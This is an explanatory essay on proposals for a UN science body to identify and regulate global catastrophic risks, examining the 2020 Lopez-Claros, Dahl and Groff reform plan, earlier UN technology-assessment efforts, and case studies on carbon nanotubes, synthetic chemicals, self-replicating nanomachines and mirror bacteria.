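# A United Nations science body to identify and manage global catastrophic risks

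## The proposal and the United Nations it would change

A United Nations science body for global catastrophic risks would be a permanent institution whose experts look for dangers to humanity as a whole, especially in new technologies, and recommend laws to guard against them. Lawyers, scientists and campaigners have proposed versions of it since the late 1960s. The fullest version is in *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, a 2020 book by Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Dahl and Maja Groff that proposes redesigning most of the UN. Lopez-Claros and Groff belong to the Global Governance Forum and Dahl to the International Environment Forum, both non-governmental organisations.

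The 2020 proposal would create two new offices at the UN. One would report on the state of the planet. The other would carry out technology assessment, the organised study of a new technology's possible good and bad effects, to inform decisions about it. Many people have wanted such offices, but this proposal differs because the offices would serve a General Assembly with the power to pass laws that bind every country.

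### What counts as a global catastrophic risk

In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) use the usual threshold for a global catastrophic risk, which is that it could plausibly kill at least a tenth of the world's people, or over 800 million today. They reserve the term existential risk for human extinction or a drastic and permanent setback to the progress of societies. Their list of hazards includes nuclear war, pandemics, biological and chemical weapons, climate change, asteroid impact, very large volcanic eruptions, artificial intelligence and solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it), with a category for risks nobody has thought of yet.

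*Advisory Mechanisms to Support Global Policymaking* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020), the book chapter that describes the science bodies, covers a wider range of problems. Its opening agenda includes climate change, environmental deterioration, nuclear proliferation, poverty and widening income gaps. Several of these would fall far short of the ten per cent threshold on their own. This matters because the case for overruling a reluctant government is strong when hundreds of millions of lives are at stake, but much weaker when the subject is income distribution. A body with the wider remit would spend much of its time on the weaker cases.

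On the narrow definition, though, the present system does have a gap. Rhodes and Kemp mapped the treaties and organisations that deal with each hazard. They found that international law covers nuclear weapons and climate change, but usually without clear means of enforcement, and that it largely or completely neglects solar geoengineering and the catastrophic uses of AI. No central body is responsible for foreseeing such risks or coordinating the response to them. The expertise that exists is spread unevenly across the treaties. At the time of their survey, the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff, a budget of some €70 million a year and a scientific advisory board, while the treaty against biological weapons had a support unit of three people.

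### Who can make rules at the UN now

The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, can discuss almost any subject but has almost no power to legislate. In *The General Assembly*, another chapter of the book, Lopez-Claros and colleagues print the current Articles 9 to 11 of the UN Charter beside their own draft replacements. Under the current text, the Assembly may make recommendations to states or to the Security Council, and it must refer to the Council any question of peace and security that calls for action. Its votes decide the UN's internal business, such as the budget and elections to other organs, but otherwise carry only moral weight. After the 2021 military coup in Myanmar, the Assembly called for an arms embargo on the country, but the call had little impact, according to World Politics Review's *The U.N. General Assembly Eyes a Bigger Role in International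 Security*.

The Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state. But any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision, and the Council's mandate is peace and security. It has used its authority on dangerous technology, notably in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A new industrial chemical or piece of software would be harder to get onto its agenda.

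The remaining option is a treaty, which binds only the states that join it. Treaties can be made quickly, as the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows. The Assembly launched the project with a resolution in December 2016, and 122 nations adopted the text on 7 July 2017, after three weeks of negotiations. But none of the states that have nuclear weapons signed it, so it does not bind them.

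Scientific advice enters this system at several points, but it is never binding. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the published research on climate change for governments, which then endorse its summaries. A treaty's expert committee examines evidence on the matters the treaty covers and reports its findings to the member states, which make the decisions. United Nations University (2025) describes such panels as supporting policymaking without prescribing policy. The experts have their own reasons not to prescribe it. *Science Advice and Global Environmental Governance* (2019) traces the legitimacy of treaty committees to the belief that they only convey research findings and leave interpretation and decisions to the states.

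The Assembly has had a science body of this kind since 1955, the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation. *Human rights and international machinery for technology assessment* (1977), a report by the UN Secretary-General, describes its early work. The committee tracked strontium-90, a long-lived radioactive product of bomb tests, through the air, soil, food and human bones, especially the bones of children. It concluded that nobody could effectively prevent the harm from worldwide fallout once the fallout had occurred, and that an end to testing would benefit present and future generations. It always stressed that controlling radiation sources required national and international decisions outside the scope of its work.

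That committee covers one subject. The International Science Council (2025), a worldwide organisation of scientific unions and academies, wants the Assembly to get better advice. It found that the Assembly has no structured way to bring evidence from across the sciences into its policymaking.

### The parts of the 2020 proposal

The science office is the part of the proposal closest to what already exists. Dahl's *Science and Global Governance* (2019), a summary published shortly before the book, proposes that the office advise on the state of the planet and monitor trends and "planetary boundaries", the limits within which the Earth's natural systems stay stable. It would build on the IPCC and on IPBES, the equivalent panel for biodiversity, and give both direct access to the Assembly. Similar expert groups would follow for chemical pollution, nuclear radiation and plastic waste, and eventually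 for land, fresh water and the oceans.

One of the body's tasks would go beyond anything the IPCC does. Scientists would determine the planetary limit for greenhouse gases, and governments would then negotiate each country's share. The proposal's premise is that only objective science can provide a sufficient basis for such a painful division. This seems too simple, because science can estimate how much damage to expect at each concentration, but how much to accept depends on values, and countries that expect different amounts of harm will disagree about it. The plan does include an Office of Ethical Assessment, whose staff would remind legislators of principles that governments have already endorsed and point out what a measure would mean for security, human rights and future generations. However, the plan gives the office no part in setting the limit.

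The technology assessment office would cover, among other subjects, geoengineering, genetic modification, nanotechnologies, the security of information systems, the manipulation of public opinion and the uses of AI. The authors' texts differ on how much power it would have. In the chapter on advisory mechanisms, it prepares reports on technologies that may require global legislation. In a later chapter, *UN Specialized Agencies and Governance for Global Risks*, it also researches the risks and advises the Assembly and the UN's specialised agencies (such as the World Health Organization) so that they can quickly issue guidelines, regulations or bans. In Dahl's summary, the office proposes the legislation itself. For genetically modified organisms, he describes a still stronger global mechanism that would review research, screen each proposal to release an organism into the environment, authorise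 the safe and useful ones and watch for side effects afterwards, as regulators do with medicines.

These are very different institutions. Governments can ignore a report. A draft law goes on the Assembly's agenda, where members who oppose it must vote it down or be seen to leave it undecided. A licensing authority decides cases on its own. An office that proposes laws for the Assembly to decide on fits the rest of the plan best. It also gives the 2020 proposal a reason to change the Charter, since the UN could set up an office that writes reports without doing so.

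Alongside the expert offices, the authors propose a Chamber of Civil Society to advise the Assembly. They take the idea from Richard Falk and Andrew Strauss, two scholars who argued in 2001 for a second chamber that would draw its authority from citizens. The Chamber's 700 to 800 members would speak for causes such as human rights, the environment and the fight against corruption, rather than for their countries. The 5,000 or so non-governmental organisations that already have consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council could supply candidates. The authors leave open whether accreditation, an independent appointments committee or some form of popular vote should determine the members. They suggest starting with a regular forum, modelled on a May 2000 meeting to which Secretary-General Kofi Annan invited 1,350 representatives. Another of their chapters, *World Parliamentary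 Assembly*, outlines an interim parliament that would advise the General Assembly until the larger reform takes place.

The larger reform is draft Article 10, which would let the Assembly "enact legislation binding upon member nations and all the peoples thereof" within fields listed in the Charter. Representatives would decide by majority in a weighted vote, and sensitive questions would require larger majorities. These laws would bind all countries without signature or ratification, the step by which each state now decides whether to accept a treaty. A state that thought a law invalid could appeal to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, but it would have to comply in the meantime unless the Court or the Assembly excused it.

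The Assembly's power to legislate would initially cover security, peace and the global environment. Further powers would be added in steps, subject to review every five years. The draft text covers only peace and security, with detailed provisions on disarmament, the forces needed to enforce it, and offences by officials, individuals and companies. The proposal acknowledges that the environment will need its own article, which has yet to be written. Nothing has been drafted for technology. This gap is awkward because the proposed technology office would study AI and the manipulation of opinion, and its assessments are expected to support global law on the handling and ownership of data. The chapter on specialised agencies would give the Assembly broader powers, allowing it to legislate in areas, as defined by the Charter, where existing agencies and treaties show a need for international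 action. Under the narrower initial list, a law about data would have to wait for one of the five-yearly reviews.

An Executive Council of 24 members would replace the Security Council. No member would have a veto, and decisions on important matters would need a two-thirds majority. The Council would answer to the Assembly, manage the UN system and make sure laws took effect, and it could merge agencies whose work overlaps. Dahl's summary also includes an International Peace Force under the Council's supervision and an International Court of Justice whose jurisdiction states could no longer decline.

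### One danger, from warning to law

Suppose a company engineers a microbe that digests plastic and plans to release it into the sea. This is the kind of modified organism Dahl worries about, and the example shows how the parts would work together.

The technology office would hear of the work early because its staff would follow the whole field of genetic modification. They would ask whether the microbe could spread from the rubbish it was designed to eat to things like fishing nets or the insulation on undersea cables, and whether anyone could stop it. The expert groups on oceans and biodiversity would supply what they knew about the waters involved. If the microbe appeared dangerous, or if nobody could answer these questions, the office would draft a law forbidding such releases without a licence and send it to the Assembly with the evidence.

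The Office of Ethical Assessment would then add its comments, presumably including the point that later generations would have to live with an organism nobody could take back. Environmental groups and coastal communities could argue over the draft in public in the Chamber of Civil Society, and scientists could answer them. The Assembly would debate the draft, amend it and vote. If it passed, it would bind every member state, including the one where the company has its laboratory. That state could appeal to the International Court of Justice, but it would have to keep the microbe on land during the appeal. The Executive Council would oversee the licensing, and monitors would report any harm from licensed releases so that the Assembly could revise the law.

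Under the present system the evidence might be just as good, but it would appear in a report, governments would decide whether to negotiate a treaty, and the company's home state could decline to join. The 2020 proposal removes both the home state's option to decline and the years that states take to ratify.

It does much less for the earlier stages. The chapter on advisory mechanisms sets no standard of proof for the technology office, so it is unclear how strong the suspicion against the microbe would have to be before drafting began. The chapter also sets no deadline for the Assembly to take up a draft, so a majority that preferred not to offend an important member could ignore it.

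### Earlier versions and their fate

The idea of a UN body to monitor technology is about as old as technology assessment. By the mid-1970s there were enough proposals for the Secretary-General to collect them in the 1977 report for the UN Commission on Human Rights. His staff first looked at the bodies that already did some assessment, including the radiation committee, the World Health Organization and the recently created UN Environment Programme. Each assessed technology only as far as its own purpose required, so some work overlapped, other fields got too little attention or none, and methods varied from laboratory analysis and inspection visits to written studies.

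Most of the proposals were essentially warning systems. At a UN seminar in Vienna in 1972, two Indian participants, Q. Ahmed and A.S. Mani, called for an early-warning system that would alert the Assembly to the effects of new technology on human rights. A Nigerian participant, A.A. Mohammed, wanted a permanent group of experts from all regions to recommend how to balance technical progress against those rights. Livingston (1970) had addressed international lawyers on the subject in *International Technology Assessment and the United Nations System*. According to the Secretary-General's report, he proposed an International Technology Assessment Board, a clearing house that would monitor new technology and commission studies of it. Eugene Skolnikoff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued for an international foundation to support research on shared global problems.

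A few people went further. At a 1967 congress, the International Union of Lawyers had asked for standing committees that would not answer to governments and would supervise research as well as comment on it. The Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza said the world would soon need an organisation to *control* global problems.

The most detailed scheme came from a group of experts whom the Secretary-General invited to Geneva in September 1975. A majority wanted two bodies. The first, a committee of UN officials and specialised agencies, would receive regular reports from national assessment offices and report to the General Assembly. The second, ten or twelve senior experts from around the world, would advise the committee informally and in confidence. Some in the group also wanted minimum guidelines for all countries, with a higher "desirable" level to aim at. In a joint statement, the group said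 international assessment should determine whether the time was right for a given innovation and whether its advantages outweighed its drawbacks, and it called a voice in such decisions a basic human right. The group did not ask for power to enforce the assessments. Members noted in discussion that the system would have to respect national sovereignty (a state's legal right to govern itself and to be bound only by rules it has accepted) and, without powers of compulsion, rely on persuasion.

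Even this met resistance inside the UN. The Food and Agriculture Organization replied that subcommittees of two existing science committees might do the work without a new body. It also doubted that anyone could separate the human-rights aspects of technology from its other aspects, and proposed a code of conduct as a first task.

One proposal in the collection dealt with a single technology, recombinant DNA, which was then a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1976 a committee of the International Council of Scientific Unions recommended a standing scientific committee that would advise governments on recombinant DNA, collect information on laboratory safety and watch for the accidental or deliberate release of engineered agents. The new committee would have had no authority over governments and no seat at the UN. Its promoters admitted that the hazards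 were still conjectural and that somebody would have to investigate whether they existed.

No general assessment body came of all this, but the UN did acquire some assessment capacity and then lost it. *The Case for Technology Assessment*, a 2012 briefing by ETC Group, a civil society organisation that campaigns on new technologies, describes what happened. In 1992 the UN had two relevant units in New York. The Centre on Transnational Corporations advised developing countries on acquiring technology, including licences and alternatives, and the Centre for Science and Technology for Development ran an early-alert system for important new technologies. Governments at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro that year took the two units for granted and called for stronger regional and national assessment as well. In 1993 the UN closed the centre on corporations and moved the science centre to Geneva,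 where it reportedly continued with a skeleton staff and almost no budget. The regional and national support did not follow either. ETC Group was arguing for a new body and had a strong reason to emphasise the loss, though its outline of events is specific enough.

The next version was much more modest. The National Research Council's *Knowledge and Diplomacy* (2002), an American study of scientific advice in the UN, recommended arrangements such as an office of science adviser. The office would design procedures for getting advice to decision-makers and leave others to look for dangers.

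ETC Group's own proposal, written for the UN's 2012 conference in Rio de Janeiro (known as Rio+20), returned to the larger ambition and offered governments several ways to achieve it. An Office of Technology Assessment attached to the General Assembly would supply regular and special reports on new technologies, their risks and the alternatives to them. A US office of the same name advised Congress until Congress closed it in 1995. A special unit within the UN's environment or sustainable development bodies could do similar work, as could a high commissioner for future generations. The most formal option was a treaty, the International Convention for the Evaluation of New Technologies. Its scientific panel would convene a working group for each technology, and its governing body would advise governments on the groups' findings.

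Under every option, ETC Group wanted assessors to follow a technology "from science to shelf" and to finish before its release. New technologies would therefore have to wait for a UN body's report before going on sale. But none of the options included a power to delay or block a release, and even the treaty process ended only in advice.

Governments took up neither the office nor the treaty. Lopez-Claros and colleagues renewed the call for a UN technology assessment office eight years later, and Rhodes and Kemp still found that nobody had the task of foreseeing catastrophic risks. Panels on single subjects have done better. United Nations University (2026) expects them to remain a key tool of the UN system and sees urgent demand for new institutions on antimicrobial resistance and emerging technologies.

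The earlier bodies may have come to nothing because they were only advisory, so governments lost little by refusing or underfunding them. That reading supports the 2020 proposal. But it is at least as reasonable to conclude that governments which would not pay for an early-alert unit in New York are unlikely to accept a legislature. The proposal acknowledges this difficulty and discusses replacing the Charter altogether if the permanent members of the Security Council block its amendment.

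### What the argument assumes

The case for the 2020 proposal starts from the claim that science can find a danger in time. The radiation committee supports this claim, since its members could measure fallout in food and bone while the tests were still going on. The proposal's other examples support it less well. It cites endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones, as a case where evidence of harm arrived after manufacturers had put them into wide use. Dahl concedes that climate scientists have tended towards cautious estimates and that some changes have then accelerated unexpectedly. There may be nothing to measure when a technology is still in the laboratory, as with recombinant DNA in 1976. The claim is therefore safest where harm has already begun, but a technology assessment office would deal largely with technologies that have not yet caused any.

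The next step in the argument is that governments will not act on advice alone. Dahl's evidence is climate change. Despite more than 30 years of increasingly pressing warnings, a framework convention and the Paris Agreement, emissions were still rising when he wrote in 2019. He and his co-authors use the word "inertia" for governments' failure to act on a danger they have been told about. But they also credit the IPCC's early reports with helping to bring about the climate convention of 1992, and its later ones with building momentum for the Paris Agreement of 2015. Advice therefore helped persuade governments to sign treaties, but they still did not cut emissions fast enough, which Dahl blames on the voluntary character of the agreements and the power of those who profit from business as usual. A more exact claim would be that advice can lead governments to make promises, but less readily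 to take costly action.

The authors therefore conclude that a body able to propose binding law would overcome the inertia. They write that one "cannot overestimate" the effect of a global process based on scientific evidence and the common interest. Their chapter on specialised agencies supports this conclusion with the analogy of a country where each citizen could choose which laws to obey.

In today's UN, the technology office's right to propose laws would produce only recommendations, because the Assembly that received its drafts can only recommend. The proposal therefore depends on reforming the Assembly, and a reformed Assembly might still be slow to act. Under the draft Article 9, national legislatures would normally choose the representatives for the first eight years, and many of those legislatures have let emissions rise. Direct election would follow in stages, but voters do not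 always reward politicians who impose costs now to prevent a disaster later.

Binding law can also fail if states ignore it. In February 2018 the Security Council, which can already issue binding decisions, demanded a 30-day ceasefire in Syria, but the fighting continued. The analogy with citizens breaks down here, because citizens who ignore the law can expect the police to enforce it. Lopez-Claros and colleagues propose compulsory courts and an international force in response, but governments would first have to agree to create them.

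## Nanomaterials and new substances: how a danger is found

The 2020 proposal's claim that science can find a danger in time is easiest to check for physical substances, because toxicologists have tested them for decades and the dates are on record. Toxicologists distinguish hazard, a substance's capacity to do harm, from risk, which also depends on exposure. Exposure is how much of the substance reaches a person or an ecosystem, and for how long. Risk is how likely and how severe the harm is at the exposure people actually have. A fibre that scars lungs is always hazardous, but it poses almost no risk inside the resin of a tennis racket. The risk may be considerable for a worker who sands the racket.

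### Why very small particles need their own tests

Nanomaterials have at least one dimension between about 1 and 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). They behave differently from the same material in bulk partly because they have much more surface area for their volume. A cube with one-centimetre sides has a surface of 6 square centimetres, but the same material divided into cubes one nanometre across has a surface of 6,000 square metres. Chemical reactions between a solid and its surroundings happen at the surface, so the powder can react far more readily than the single cube. At the smallest sizes, confining the electrons also changes properties such as colour and conductivity. Gold particles a few nanometres across are useful catalysts, although gold in bulk is inert.

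Size also affects exposure, because particles this small can reach the air sacs deep in the lungs, and some pass from there into the blood. A regulator therefore cannot assume that safety data on the bulk material hold for the nanoscale form, or that the nanoscale form is always worse. The nanoscale form needs its own tests, and may need new ones if its length or coating changes.

### Carbon nanotubes

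Carbon nanotubes are sheets of carbon one atom thick, rolled into tubes. They are very strong and conduct electricity, and manufacturers add them to plastics and battery electrodes. Sumio Iijima's 1991 paper in *Nature* brought them to wide attention. In 1998 Robert Service, a journalist at *Science*, asked whether they would be the next asbestos.

Nanotubes came under suspicion because some are long, thin and durable. Cells called macrophages clean the lungs by swallowing particles. If a fibre is too long to swallow and too durable to dissolve, it stays where it is, and the inflammation around it can lead decades later to mesothelioma, a cancer of the membrane that lines the chest and abdomen.

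Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues tested this idea in a pilot study published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2008. They injected 50 micrograms of material into the abdominal cavity of mice, whose lining resembles that of the chest. Some mice received long nanotubes and others short or tangled ones. Comparison groups received long asbestos fibres, short asbestos fibres or carbon black, a sooty carbon powder. Within a week, the long nanotubes caused inflammation and granulomas (small lumps of immune cells), much as the long asbestos did. The short and tangled nanotubes and the carbon black had little effect. This suggested that length was the cause, since all the nanotubes were carbon.

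Poland's team followed mice for a week, which is too short for cancer to appear, and injected the fibres into the abdomen, whereas people inhale them. Also in 2008, Atsuya Takagi and colleagues injected mice with 3 milligrams of nanotubes or blue asbestos, sixty times Poland's dose, and followed them for about six months. These mice lacked one working copy of a gene that suppresses tumours. Mesothelioma developed in 14 of 16 mice given nanotubes and in 14 of 18 given blue asbestos. Other toxicologists objected that the dose was far too high to show much about the risk to people.

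The more realistic experiment did not come until 2016. Tatsuya Kasai and colleagues had rats breathe MWNT-7, a commercial type of nanotube, for six hours a day, five days a week, for two years. Each group of 50 males and 50 females breathed air containing 0, 0.02, 0.2 or 2 milligrams of nanotubes per cubic metre. Lung cancers increased significantly in males at the two higher concentrations and in females at the highest. The team found no mesothelioma of the chest lining, the disease expected from the comparison with asbestos.

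Regulators acted before this study was published. In 2013, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended a workplace limit of 1 microgram per cubic metre, based on shorter animal studies of lung damage. This limit is one two-hundredth of the lowest concentration at which Kasai's rats developed significantly more cancers. In 2014, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classed MWNT-7 as possibly carcinogenic to humans but found too little evidence to classify any other nanotube.

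Science did reasonably well. The warning came seven years after Iijima's paper, and the first limits came before anyone had linked nanotubes to cancer in humans. If regulators had waited for human cases, the limits might have taken thirty or forty years, as they did with asbestos. But scientists knew what to look for only because asbestos had killed a great many people, and 25 years of work produced a firm answer for only one of many products.

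### Whether nanomaterials could be catastrophic

Nothing in these studies suggests a global catastrophe. The people at risk are mainly those who breathe the dust at work, and the remedies are ventilation, masks and exposure limits. Nanotubes do not multiply, so the harm is limited by how much factories make. Toxicity of this kind is a good reason for labour laws, but not for overriding national sovereignty.

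The catastrophic fear was about self-replicating machines. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He warned that if such replicators escaped, they might turn the living world into more replicators, an outcome that became known as "grey goo". Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a large audience in *Wired* in 2000.

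Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, replied that the machines were impossible. Any "fingers" small enough to place single atoms would be made of atoms themselves, so they would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already assemble molecules with great precision. Neither man won the argument, but interest in the danger declined anyway. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering told the British government that they saw no evidence that self-replicating machines would arrive in the foreseeable future, and recommended focusing on loose nanoparticles instead. The same year, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular factories would not need free-roaming replicators. They were now more concerned about deliberate misuse, for example in weapons, than about an accident.

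The fear faded because nobody was building the machines and the man who had raised it no longer thought the accident likely, but no experiment had settled whether it could happen. A technology office in 1986 could have said little more than that the idea broke no law of physics and should be reviewed again in ten years.

### Untested chemicals and the planetary limit

The main difficulty with synthetic chemicals is their number. Zhanyun Wang and colleagues (2020) combined 22 official inventories from 19 countries and regions, and counted more than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures registered for production and use. Allan, Gutiérrez and Petersmann (2026), in *Summary of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution*, report that most of these have little or no safety data, and repeat a UN estimate that producers create 1.4 new substances every second. That would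 be about 44 million a year, so almost none of them can be reaching the market, and the count of 350,000 is a better guide to the backlog of chemicals to assess.

Even strict regulators are behind in assessing chemicals. Katherine Richardson and colleagues (2023) noted that about 80 per cent of the chemicals registered under the European Union's main chemicals law had been in use for at least ten years without the authorities assessing their safety, though companies may well have submitted data on them.

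Shah (2026), in *The Global Framework on Chemicals*, cites a WHO estimate that selected chemicals caused about two million deaths in 2019. The true figure is higher, because the estimate covers only a small number of exposures. But at two million deaths a year, it would take 400 years to reach 800 million, the usual threshold for a global catastrophic risk. Chemical pollution would qualify only if some substance damaged a system that everyone depends on.

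Earth system scientists' planetary boundaries framework, which the 2020 proposal wants its science office to monitor, includes a limit for "novel entities", meaning synthetic chemicals, plastics and other things new to nature. In 2022 Linn Persson and colleagues concluded that humanity had passed this limit. They argued that production and releases were growing faster than anyone's capacity to assess and monitor them, though they had no measured level of pollution at which the planet would change state. Chemical production had risen fiftyfold since 1950. Richardson and colleagues then defined the limit more precisely as the share of synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety testing, and set the safe level at zero.

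By that definition, a single untested chemical puts the planet over the limit. The number therefore measures how little regulators know, and the planet could be outside the boundary but undamaged, or inside it and in serious trouble. Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist had already objected to the wider framework in 2012, arguing that chemical pollution, like several of the other categories, has no planetary threshold and does its harm locally and regionally. This criticism seems right for most toxic substances. A law based on the novel entities limit would in effect be a law about testing, which may be a good idea but can be justified without claiming that the planet has a breaking point.

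Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are the one strong counterexample. They were popular because they were neither toxic nor flammable, and they would have passed an ordinary toxicity test. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the whole planet from ultraviolet light. In an earlier paper, from 2013, Persson and colleagues had such cases in mind when they set out three conditions that together make a chemical a threat to the planet as a whole: it disrupts a vital Earth system, nobody notices until the problem is already global, and the effect is hard to reverse. These conditions would be more useful to a body concerned with catastrophe than the share of untested chemicals, because it could use them to pick out the few substances that might pose such a threat.

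### Mirror bacteria, a warning before the thing exists

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth almost always uses only one form of each. For example, amino acids are almost exclusively left-handed, while sugars are right-handed, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Chemists can already make mirror-image molecules, some of which may become useful drugs because the body is slow to break them down. A mirror bacterium would be a living, reproducing cell built entirely from the reversed forms. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life.

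In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries, including two Nobel laureates, published an analysis in *Science*, with a detailed technical report, urging that nobody create mirror bacteria. Two members of the group write in Think Global Health that some of the signatories had spent years working towards this technology.

They argue that a mirror bacterium might escape both immune systems and the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check, because all of these identify bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and water like an invasive species. Few antibiotics would work, because most also fit their targets by shape. WHO thinks new treatments for people should be possible, though extremely difficult to develop and distribute in time. It thinks protecting all the other species at risk would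 probably be impossible.

Toxicologists could test carbon nanotubes on mice, but the decisive test on mirror bacteria would require making the organisms it is meant to help prevent. The warning therefore rests on inference from known biology. The last step of that inference is the weakest, because a mirror bacterium that escaped its enemies would still have to feed itself and compete in the wild. The *Science* group allowed for this by inviting contrary evidence, and its recommendation would lapse if compelling evidence showed that mirror life posed no extraordinary danger.

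Few people have publicly argued for creating a mirror organism. According to WHO, even its main suggested benefit, cheap production of mirror-image molecules, can be achieved by other means. The disagreement is mostly about how much to restrict, and how soon. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image proteins, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms remained a distant prospect and that the alarm should not stop research on the molecules. The UK Government's *Mirror life* records that a government roundtable in January 2025 had also asked for a clear line between the organisms and the molecules, so that regulation would not stifle useful research. But some scientists want to ban certain enabling technologies as well as the finished organism, and that proposal is disputed.

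A second kind of doubt came up in a discussion at WHO's headquarters, described in *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) by GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to prepare diplomats for coming technologies. The account points out that public concern has focused on an organism that may never exist. It also says that mainstream public agencies paid for the early research, while much of the recent campaign has links to philanthropies concerned with existential risk. These points are a fair reason to examine the argument closely, but they do not identify a flaw in it. The signatories with careers in the field also had more to lose than to gain from a ban.

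Official bodies have generally taken the warning seriously. *Mirror Life*, a brief published on 9 March 2026 by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, called the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". It proposed a global forum to define "red lines" before the technology becomes feasible. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. WHO has pointed governments to its existing guidance on responsible research. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has convened an international Mirror Life Policy Working Group to recommend ways to prevent mirror life, according to its page on the group.

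None of these statements binds a government or a laboratory. Estimates of the time left are fairly consistent. WHO and the Advisory Board both say at least a decade, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, by Glickstein and colleagues at the research institute RAND (2026), gives ten to thirty years. A participant in the Geneva discussion asked how other countries could hold the rich ones to account if only about a dozen states had the resources to do the research and those states also chose the red lines. Two panellists cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, which they thought states had complied with because its benefits were broad. The comparison is imperfect because the ozone hole had already been observed when governments negotiated that treaty.

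This case only partly supports the 2020 proposal. Scientists first warned against mirror organisms in 1992, according to BBC Science Focus, yet WHO says nobody carried out a thorough risk assessment until the 2024 group did so on its own initiative. A permanent office with money for such studies could have commissioned one sooner. But the UN's present advisers responded about fifteen months after the assessment appeared, without any change to the Charter. Governments have not yet made a decision.

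### Who watches now

The most practical work on nanomaterials takes place at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. It set up a Working Party on Manufactured Nanomaterials in 2006. From 2007 to 2015, governments and companies in its testing programme shared the work of examining 13 materials, including carbon nanotubes, silver and titanium dioxide, for 59 properties and effects. Much of what they learned was about the test methods. In 2013 the OECD's Council concluded that the methods used for ordinary chemicals generally suit nanomaterials but sometimes need adapting, and the OECD has since revised several of them, including those for inhalation.

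The OECD also has one binding rule, a 1981 Council decision that requires members to accept one another's safety data if the laboratory followed OECD test guidelines and good laboratory practice. This saves money and reduces animal testing, and it makes it hard for a government to dismiss a finding just because it came from abroad. The rule covers only the data, so each government still decides whether to restrict a substance. The OECD can neither order a company to test a product nor take one off the market.

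Poorer countries had more say in the Strategic Approach to International Chemicals Management, a voluntary programme that began in 2006 and included industry and campaign groups as well as governments. Its 2009 conference named nanotechnologies and manufactured nanomaterials an "emerging policy issue", which led to workshops, guidance and exchanges of information but created no duties. The Global Framework on Chemicals succeeded it in 2023, with five objectives and 28 targets. At the framework's first conference, in Geneva in November 2026, participants agreed on an initial set of indicators to measure progress towards some of the targets, as reported in Eco-Business' *Global chemicals conference adopts measures to track progress*. The framework can show which countries are falling behind, but governments still have to use a treaty to make controlling a particular substance a legal duty.

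The newest body comes closest to the 2020 proposal on pollution. In June 2025, in Punta del Este, Uruguay, governments established the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution. According to IDDRI, a French policy institute, they had also considered building on the UN's existing reports on chemicals and waste or setting up expert groups on particular themes. A UN Environment Programme study concluded that an independent panel like the IPCC would be better because it would make the subject more visible and give governments more of a stake in it.

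Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025) lists the five functions that the founding decision gives the panel. The most relevant is "horizon scanning", or looking for new problems early and proposing evidence-based ways to deal with them. The panel will also assess current problems, keep policymakers and the public informed, share information with countries, and build scientific capacity, especially in developing countries. A committee of experts nominated by the UN's five regional groups will guide the science. Nanomaterials fit easily within this mandate, but mirror bacteria probably do not, since they would be organisms.

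The panel may not prescribe policy, and its findings will create no legal obligations. Governments approve its work programme and endorse its reports. They must decide matters of substance by consensus, so a few governments could delay an assessment of a product they export. Some delegates had wanted a vote as a last resort so that no government could veto a decision, but others thought that voting on science would damage the panel's legitimacy. Governments also could not agree that the panel's stated objective should mention protecting human health and the environment, and those words remain in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark disputed text.

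Any body of this kind would face two further difficulties. The first is the breadth of its subject. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) contrasts the handful of greenhouse gases that the IPCC assesses with the hundreds of thousands of chemicals, plus waste and air pollution, that the new panel must cover. The second is that producers hold much of the safety data privately. The panel cannot compel them to share it, and it has not yet adopted a conflict-of-interest policy for experts who may have worked for them.

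Its first plenary, in Geneva from 2 to 6 February 2026, made almost no progress. Delegates elected a Chilean chair, Osvaldo Álvarez Pérez, and most of the bureau that steers the panel's business. They adopted no agenda, rules of procedure or report, did not choose a location for the secretariat, and could not agree to set up a trust fund. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the first session of the Plenary* (2026) attributes this to a small group of countries that refused to advance anything else until the rules were complete. It reports that 21 of 52 rules were provisionally agreed, while Allan and colleagues report 12 of 50.

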